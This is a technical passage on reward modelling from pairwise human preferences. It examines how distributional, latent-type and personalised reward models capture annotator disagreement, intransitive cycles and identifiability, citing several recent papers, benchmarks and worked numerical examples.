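The scores in the three-rater example form a set of intransitive dice. Each response's three scores are a row of the Lo Shu, an ancient Chinese magic square, and Lebedev lists these rows as the classical three-sided set. Rolling two of the dice is the same as drawing a rater separately for each of two responses, so each response beats the next in the cycle with probability 5/9.

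A categorical model that stored all nine scores correctly would therefore predict 55.6 percent for each link of the cycle, but the true rate is 66.7 percent. The prediction is too low because the model does not record which scores came from the same person.

Training wouldn't necessarily arrive at the raters' scores, because other distributions fit the comparisons better:

| Model | Predicted rates around the cycle | Log loss |
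|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.693 |
| Gaussian, best fit | 67%, 50%, 50% | 0.674 |
| Categorical, with the raters' actual scores | 56%, 56%, 56% | 0.662 |
| Categorical, best fit | 63%, 63%, 60% | 0.641 |
| Pairwise | 67%, 67%, 67% | 0.637 |

The Gaussian model approaches its best fit by making one response's spread enormous compared with the others'. That response then ties with the other two, whose means can match the remaining link in the cycle. The best categorical fit closely resembles Lebedev's example, in which one response has no spread. But the raters disagreed about every response, and by symmetry any of the three could end up with the unusual spread. In this case, a developer can't tell from the fitted distributions which responses are divisive.

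Independent draws can also give wrong predictions when there is no cycle. Suppose half of annotators love an answer, half hate it, and everybody prefers a copy with a typo corrected to the original. If the model gives both versions the correct wide distribution, the corrected one wins only 75 percent of the time instead of 100. The model could fix this by narrowing both distributions, but they would then no longer represent the disagreement about the answer.

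### The original experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions in 2023 on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier, half of which came from GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, it matched the annotator's label 63 percent of the time, so the relabelled data probably also contained a lot of noise.

The Gaussian model's r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two together. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both models, the lower r² for the pooled labels reflected the hidden context that pooling had added, even though neither model was given information about the two criteria. But the two models' values for the same data differed so much that an r² of 0.6, for example, means little by itself. It is useful mainly for comparing datasets under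 the same model.

They then used the distributions to score responses more cautiously. A helpful answer to a dangerous request does well on one criterion and badly on the other, so it should have a wide spread. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, instead of the mean, penalises that spread. The table shows results on the same 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts as before:

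| Model trained on pooled labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious scoring, the categorical model preferred harmful responses 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the scalar model, but its agreement on helpfulness was two points lower. The distributions alone didn't help, since both distributional models did worse than the scalar model when scored by their means. The method is most useful when the labels don't record which criterion the annotator used, because with that record a developer could train a separate scalar reward for each criterion and choose how to combine them.

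This caution isn't always desirable. In the admissions example, students' utilities for the grant response have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A bell curve with those values has its 1st percentile at −9, but no student rates the response below −1. Because the curve is symmetric, a response that a few people love gets the same penalty as one that a few people hate. A categorical distribution could in principle avoid this, but the comparisons don't show how strongly each student feels.

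### Do ordinary rewards reflect disagreement?

A scalar reward model could represent disagreement between annotators by giving two responses similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this happens, using the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least some felt strongly. That was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

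The scores hardly reflected these splits. A regression model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings placed the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Two large reward models and several smaller ones were no better than chance at identifying split pairs by their small score gaps. The scalar models had an AUROC (the probability that a random split pair looks more divisive than a random agreed pair) between 0.40 and 0.49, where chance is 0.5. Even models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did no better than chance.

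The paper attributes most disagreements to taste or to ambiguous prompts, with response length the most common factor. This attribution is based on judgments from reading examples, so it doesn't establish that the same annotator would make the same choice again.

The original Gaussian method was only slightly better than chance at detecting splits (0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2) and much worse than a scalar reward at predicting which response annotators preferred (53 percent against 65 percent on MultiPref). The paper's own Gaussian model uses more of the annotation. It treats a gap of less than 0.5 between two sampled rewards as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger gap as a strong one. During training, it also lets the two rewards vary together, by an amount that depends on how many annotators called the pair a tie, which partly addresses the problem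 of near-copies. This model matched the scalar rewards' accuracy and raised the detection score to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.65, which is still far from reliable.

### Where does the spread come from?

Comparisons alone can't determine a Gaussian model's zero point or scale, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves every predicted rate unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If a response passes a threshold of 0 with probability 84 percent and a threshold of 1 with probability 50 percent, its mean and standard deviation must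 both be 1. If it passes the lower threshold with probability 69 percent instead, and the higher one still with probability 50 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

The extra labels improved accuracy on RewardBench. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7 percent with Bradley–Terry, 73.2 with the plain Gaussian and 80.4 with the version that used labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, that version scored slightly lower than Bradley–Terry (58.2 against 59.3 percent). Scoring responses by a lower percentile improved the choice among several answers, as judged by a larger reward model.

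These gains may not come from modelling disagreement. Fang and colleagues produced the threshold labels by scoring each response with a stronger reward model or a language-model judge, so their method learned from information that the Bradley–Terry and plain Gaussian models didn't have. The labels also came from a single score per response, so they fix a scale but contain no information about how much people differ.

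*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the categorical approach instead. It takes the distribution directly from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a set of ratings, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models. It argues that a distribution with several peaks can represent disagreement among annotators. But the method still treats the two responses' ratings as independent, so the 61.8 percent limit applies. Better accuracy at picking the preferred response also isn't evidence that the peaks correspond to groups of annotators.

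*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) provides the most direct check against human disagreement. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a reward, as image generators do with pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have any shape. The paper compares these samples with repeated human ratings of the same responses in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. For correctness, the model did better than that baseline on one measure of distance and worse on two.

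The predicted distributions had separate peaks for 38 percent of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63 percent of those whose ratings included both low and high values. The model therefore captures some real disagreement, but it also predicts separate peaks for many responses on which people nearly agree.

Wang and colleagues made this check with a version trained on ratings, not comparisons. To train a version on comparisons, they had to invent target rewards that always put the chosen response one point above the rejected one, so that version's spread depends partly on an arbitrary number.

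The distributions were more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing a response. When the ratings-trained model skipped the 30 percent of cases where it was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 points on another. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean reward improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points when the model had to answer every case.

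### Distributions over whole reward functions

None of these models records which rewards for different responses come from the same viewpoint. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps that information by learning a collection of reward functions, each of which scores every response from one consistent viewpoint. It aims, for every pair, to match the share of reward functions favouring a response to the share of annotators who favour it.

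Three reward functions with the raters' own rankings reproduce the three-rater cycle exactly, with predicted rates of two-thirds instead of five-ninths. The method also handles the typo example, because every function can prefer the corrected copy while the functions disagree about the answer itself. It needs no annotator identities or predefined groups. But it can't reproduce a cycle that breaks the triangle inequality, because a collection of reward functions is a mixture of rankings, which always satisfies that inequality.

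## Can hidden annotator types be learned from comparisons?

If a dataset records which comparisons came from the same annotator, a developer can try to infer which reward function each annotator follows. A latent-type model assumes that annotators fall into K types and that each type has its own scalar reward. Nobody labels the types. The model has to learn the share η_k of annotators in each type, the reward r_k of each type, and how likely each annotator is to belong to it. The probability of all the choices one annotator made is

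P(choices) = Σ_k η_k Π_j σ(r_k(chosen_j) − r_k(rejected_j)),

where j runs over that person's comparisons. The product sits inside the sum because a person keeps the same type throughout. With one comparison per person there is nothing to multiply, and the formula becomes an ordinary mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

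### Finding two types among four annotators

The usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating people's types and refitting the rewards. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev each compare a detailed answer with a short one on four prompts, and pick the detailed answer 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Detailed answers win 8 of the 16 pooled comparisons, so a scalar reward gives the two styles equal scores.

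To look for two types, we start from a rough guess that half of annotators pick detailed answers 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent. In the expectation step, we calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type. Ben's three detailed choices and one short one have a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.086 under the first type and 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.038 under the second, so he has a 69 percent probability of belonging to the first. In the maximisation step, we refit each type to everybody's choices, weighting each person by these probabilities. The first type's rate for detailed answers rises from 60 to 72 percent, and we start the next round with the updated rates.

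| | Detailed answers chosen | Probability of type 1, round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 4 | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 69% | 86% | 98% |
| Cleo | 1 of 4 | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Dev | 0 of 4 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Type 1's refitted rate for detailed answers | | 72% | 83% | 87% |

The first type ends up scoring detailed answers 1.9 higher than short ones, and the second type scores short answers 1.9 higher than detailed ones. If the starting guess had put both types at 50 percent, every annotator would have been equally likely to belong to either, and the procedure would never have separated the two types.

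*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies this method to language models. The researchers train one language model per type instead of one reward model, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They choose the starting groups with a simpler clustering algorithm.

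In the three-rater cycle, linking each person's answers improves prediction as much as possible. A model given the three rankings but not the rater's identity predicts the first answer no better than the pooled rates do, with a log loss of 0.637. If that answer is "A over B", the rater could be 1 or 3, and if it is "B over A", the rater must be 2. The average log loss on the second answer therefore falls to 0.462. Any two answers identify the rater, so the model can predict the third with certainty.

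### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Suppose the data don't show which comparisons came from the same annotator, and all three pairs of responses split 50–50. Two equal groups with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would produce these rates, and so would six equal groups, one for each possible ranking. The difference matters to a developer who can show users two responses, because showing A and C gives everyone their favourite in the first population but leaves out the third of people in the second who prefer B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds the possibility that people with no preference had to choose anyway.

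A cycle narrows the possible mixtures of rankings, and a strong enough cycle leaves only one. If each link holds exactly two-thirds of the time, the three rates add up to 200 percent. No ranking can agree with all three links, so every ranking in the mixture must agree with two, and only Condorcet's three rankings do. Each disagrees with a different link, so its share is 100 percent minus that link's rate, here one-third. The same subtraction gives the groups of 45, 40 and 15 percent in the earlier example.

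This no longer holds if the cycle is any weaker. An earlier section used six groups to explain a cycle with 60 percent on every link, with each response the favourite of a third of people. Four groups fit equally well if 40 percent of people rank the responses B > C > A and 20 percent each rank them C > A > B, A > B > C and A > C > B. In that population, only 20 percent of people like C best.

Asking people for the best of three would settle which mixture is right, if they choose among three by the same rankings they use for two. Anyone who prefers A to B either puts A first, or puts C first and A second. So

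share ranking C, A, B = P(A beats B) − P(A is the best of three),

and the other five shares follow in the same way. These are still shares of judgments, not of people.

### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram and colleagues prove a more general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with weights that differ from person to person. If each person makes only one binary comparison, even data from infinitely many people doesn't reveal how the weights are distributed. In their counterexample, half of the people have weights β and the other half have −β. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the two halves cancel and every pair splits 50–50, whatever β is. If each person instead picks the best of three responses, one choice per person is enough to identify the distribution.

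Suppose half of people give a divisive response a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, while everyone gives two bland responses 0. All three pairs split 50–50, as they would if everyone were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the people who like the divisive response pick it 79 percent of the time and the others pick it 6 percent of the time, for an average of 43 percent. If everyone were indifferent, the divisive response would get 33 percent.

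A 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues gives the positive result, but only under demanding conditions. The developer must know the relevant features, and the responses must vary along all of them, including by very small amounts. The weights people give these features must be unrelated to which responses they see. Choices must follow the three-way version of Bradley–Terry exactly, because the proof uses that formula to separate randomness in one person's choices from differences between people.

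In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, three-way choices helped but were far from solving the problem:

| Accuracy for the two opposed types | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53% | 51% |
| Types inferred from one binary choice per person | 52% | 55% |
| Types inferred from one three-way choice per person | 58% | 58% |
| True types known | 76% | 77% |

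The paper's title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", and according to its text, no finite number of binary comparisons per person is enough to identify hidden types. Its proof covers only one comparison per person. A second is enough to distinguish the two populations in its counterexample. If people in one population have reward gaps of 2 or −2, each picks their preferred style 88 percent of the time, so 79 percent pick the same style on two similar prompts. If everyone in the other population is indifferent, only 50 percent do. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied binary comparisons from one person reveal that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

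*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a population consists of exactly two Bradley–Terry types, binary comparisons almost always determine both types and their shares. The exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random.

The two results are compatible because Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of types, while the theorem for two types rules out most of the alternatives in advance. Two equal groups with opposite rewards are one of the theorem's exceptions. The theorem also needs several responses to the same prompt. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 preference rates, but two types have 2n − 1 unknowns (n − 1 score gaps each, plus the split between them). The citation example, with three responses, has three rates and five unknowns, so no method could recover its 60 and 40 percent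 groups from the pooled rates alone. Five responses is the smallest number that could be enough. The mixtures fitted to language models used 50 items, well above this minimum. Ordinary preference datasets have two responses per prompt, which is too few unless the model can carry what it learns about types from one prompt to another.

### What do the methods need to know about annotators?

*Pareto-optimal learning* needs the least information about annotators. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) defines a hidden context group as annotators who rank everything in the data identically. It proves that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for some annotators and worse for none. A developer can therefore search for Pareto-optimal policies without knowing who belongs to which group. However, real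 labels are far from noiseless, and a Pareto-optimal policy may be a compromise that isn't the best policy for any group. For example, if half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, always giving B is Pareto-optimal, although B is nobody's favourite.

*MiCRo* also starts from ordinary binary labels, then trains a router that weights each part of the mixture according to the context. The router needs only 50 labelled examples per attribute. In the paper's main test of personalisation, however, the context states which criterion the user cares about. This is useful when users say what they want, but it means the context is no longer hidden.

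Other methods need several comparisons from the same person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) summarises each person's taste as a short vector, z, instead of sorting people into a fixed number of types. One network takes a person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. A second network takes a response and z and outputs a reward. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises distributions of z that stray far from a standard bell curve, which discourages the model from drawing distinctions between people that don't improve its predictions.

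In Poddar and colleagues' method, the learned rewards varied greatly in size between people, which made it harder to train a single policy for everyone in simulated tasks such as navigating a maze. They replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer the response to others in the data, which is in effect a Borda count for one person.

*PAL* (Chen and Rege, 2024) assumes that each person prefers the response closest to their ideal point, as in the earlier example of length and detail. The model learns a shared space and uses a mixture to describe where people's ideal points lie in it. It can then place a new user from a few comparisons. Since ideal points in two dimensions can produce Condorcet's three rankings, such a model can reproduce a pooled cycle while keeping each individual's preferences consistent.

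Early results for these methods were impressive but came from simulated users. Poddar and colleagues created two users from UltraFeedback's ratings, one who judges only by helpfulness and one who judges only by honesty. Their method predicted 76 percent of choices with a Llama 2 model, compared with 47 percent for a single scalar reward. They had removed the pairs on which both users agreed, so a single reward for both users could hardly do better than chance. With four simulated users and a smaller model, the figures were 61 and 53 percent.

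### Do these methods predict real people better?

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 participants in PRISM, a dataset that focuses on values and controversial topics. It kept only people with at least five comparisons, and only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. The typical person contributed 7 comparisons in the Arena data and 22 in PRISM. In the paper's method, a language model uses each user's earlier choices to write a short description of them, called a persona.

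*P-GenRM* (2026) reran the main methods on this benchmark and added one of its own. It trains a language model to infer what a user cares about from their history, write out criteria for the current question, and score each response against them. The table shows accuracy with the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward for everybody | 67.2% | 63.3% |
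| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Bradley–Terry reward with written personas | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The two latent-variable methods did worse than a single reward used for all annotators. The test was partly unfair, because the single reward was trained on the full, unfiltered datasets, with tens of thousands of comparisons, while the personalised methods depended on much smaller sets. Still, modelling differences between people didn't make up for having less data about what they have in common. Written personas made little difference either way, and in the original study all their gains over the single reward were within the margin of error.

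*P-GenRM* gained 5.5 points over the single reward on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Some of the improvement probably comes from reasoning before scoring and from training that drew on OpenAI's o3, rather than from information about the user. The paper doesn't report how its trained model performs without the user's history.

The last refinement in *P-GenRM* comes closest to testing for latent types. It sorts users into 50 clusters and can score a response using the preferences of similar users. Scores from eight similar users alone gave an accuracy of 66.9 percent on Arena and 57.7 percent on PRISM, both below the single reward. Adding those eight scores to 16 based on the user's own history raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Arena and 1.4 on PRISM, but 32 scores based only on the user's own history did almost as well. Adding 16 similar users instead of eight made the results worse. Similar users'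 preferences are therefore only modestly useful in addition to a user's own history, at least with clusters of this kind.

Accuracy on this benchmark can't reach 100 percent if annotators are inconsistent. A small repetition experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that annotators pick the response they like better only four times out of five. If that is right, a perfect personalised reward would score 80 percent.

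*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids noisy choices by constructing the right answers. It takes questions from 2,830 users, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that meets those criteria and one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best model tested, and it picked the right response at most 75.9 percent of the time in each of three subject areas. It did this without seeing the user's history, so much of what these users wanted was predictable from the question. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, with human helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones.

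In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, variational preference learning beat a plain Bradley–Terry reward by 6 to 10 points in two areas and lost by 1 point in the third, while PAL performed at chance. These differences are weak evidence about personalisation, because the comparison withheld users' histories and each user had only one question. When Ma and colleagues supplied the raw histories, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often exceeded its level without histories, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria.

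*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026) found that personalised answers are hard to judge. Trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, similar to strong language-model judges such as GPT-5.4. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, and they were rating answers written for somebody else rather than saying what they would want themselves.

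### How many answers does each person have to give?

The number of comparisons needed to identify a new user's type depends on how much the types differ. In the opening example, the two types pick detailed answers 87 and 13 percent of the time, and two comparisons are usually enough to identify the type with more than 95 percent confidence. If the rates were 60 and 40 percent, it would take about 36 comparisons. Types that differ this little may not be worth separating.

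*SynthesizeMe!* found that each additional comparison from a user raised a language-model judge's accuracy on Arena by about 0.8 points. But few users provide many comparisons, and only 4,169 of the 23,025 Arena comparisons in the paper's training data came from people with enough history for a persona. Poddar and colleagues matched the performance of random questions with half as many by choosing questions whose answers would reveal the most about z, though they tested this on simulated navigation, not on text.

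On PRISM, a large judge given a user's demographics was about 4 points less accurate than one given examples of the user's earlier choices, and no more accurate than one given no information about the user. People of the same age or nationality evidently don't form a type in the sense these models require.

With small samples, the model can also infer types that don't exist. If Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev had all chosen by flipping coins, there would be a 15 percent chance that none of them split their choices two against two, and expectation–maximisation would readily fit two types to such a result. A developer can guard against this by withholding some of each person's comparisons from the model and checking whether the inferred type predicts them. The written personas can be checked in a similar way. A language model judged the best personas a strong match for what the user had said they wanted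 in 56 percent of cases, but it also judged 46 to 47 percent of personas paired with a random user a strong match. Most of what the personas describe therefore applies to many people.

All the methods that track individual annotators require a record linking each person's answers. This record can be sensitive because choices on topics like those in PRISM may reveal a person's politics or religion. A written persona at least lets the user see and correct what the system has inferred, unlike a vector of numbers.

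*Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) suggests a way to assume less about what people of the same type share. In its model, they rank the options in the same order but can use different scales, like two patients who prefer the same treatments but rate pain differently. Knowing the possible orderings still makes it quicker to find what suits a new person. However, the method learns from numerical ratings, and someone has to supply the orderings.

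### When one policy must serve every type

A developer who can't personalise responses has to combine the types' rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine them response by response that always gives a well-defined answer. If each person has equal weight, this is the average reward.

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose type 1 gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, while type 2 gives A 3 and B 1. A developer who maximises the reward of the worst-off type would choose B, since the lower reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. Adding 5 to both of type 1's rewards leaves all its choices unchanged, but the developer would then choose A. The average reward is half a point higher for A in both cases.

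Averaging rewards also assumes that people who answer more consistently care more. In a Bradley–Terry model, a large reward gap means that a person answers consistently, so the average gives more weight to consistent people. Comparisons can't show whether those people also care more.

Chidambaram and colleagues protect the worst-off type by minimising the largest regret, where a type's regret is how much reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Adding 5 to a type's rewards raises its reward under both policies equally, so its regret stays the same and the problem with constants doesn't arise. In the example, choosing A two-thirds of the time gives each type a regret of two-thirds of a point. The theorem doesn't cover regret because regret depends on what else could have been chosen as well as on the rewards of one response. In a simulation based on opinion polls from four countries,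 the worst group's regret was 1.73 with this approach, compared with 3.18 for one model trained on pooled data.

Knowing the types can change which response comes first even without personalisation. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equal groups:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
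| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

A scalar reward trained on pooled comparisons picks the medium summary, which has the lowest average reward. This is again due to saturation, because an enthusiast's vote counts for little more than the vote of someone with a mild preference. *The Sign Estimator* makes the same criticism of standard training. The best single policy has an average reward of 1.33, but giving each person their favourite summary would average 3, so most of the possible gain here requires knowing who is asking.

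Computing the average takes some information about annotators, and Shirali and colleagues examine how much. With a second comparison from the same annotator for each one in the data, a developer can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and correct the predicted win rate:

average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap.

Suppose half of people have a gap of 3 in favour of A and the other half a gap of −1. A then wins 61 percent of the time. Standard training assumes that the average gap of 1 would produce a rate of 73 percent, so fitting it to the 61 percent rate gives a gap of only 0.45. The corrected formula predicts 55 percent, which is too low but has half the error of the 73 percent prediction.

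If every type answers every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly. In the same example, both types choose A 25.6 percent of the time and both choose B 3.5 percent of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or e², and 2 is the sum of the two types' gaps. This works for any number of Bradley–Terry types because their odds multiply. But it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, which is 29 percent of them here. With ten types, each equally likely to choose A or B, it would be 0.2 percent. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that trains the language model directly on comparisons can use the remaining data and still guarantee the right policy. A developer can avoid this limit by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, but that takes more training and storage.

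### Annotators who fit no type

This assumes that each annotator has a consistent scalar reward. If some annotators have cyclic preferences, the model will either assign them to the type that fits least badly or add a type that scores the options nearly equally. Either way, it will treat their cycles as noise.

Linked answers make this easy to detect. Under any Bradley–Terry type, a person who judges each pair once has at most a one in eight chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A, and the chance is that high only if all three have equal scores. Mixing types cannot raise this limit. In May's experiment, 17 of 62 students gave the same cycle. Even at the limit, that many would do so in fewer than one in 800 experiments.

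That result rules out fixed types with scalar rewards, but not hidden context. A student who judged each pair by a randomly chosen criterion would produce that cycle 30 percent of the time. To describe such a person, the model would have to infer a type for each judgment, so linking the person's answers would help much less. Poddar and colleagues note that their approach also works with other models of choice, so for people whose preferences really are cyclic, each type could have a pairwise preference model instead of a scalar reward. That would require even more comparisons per person.
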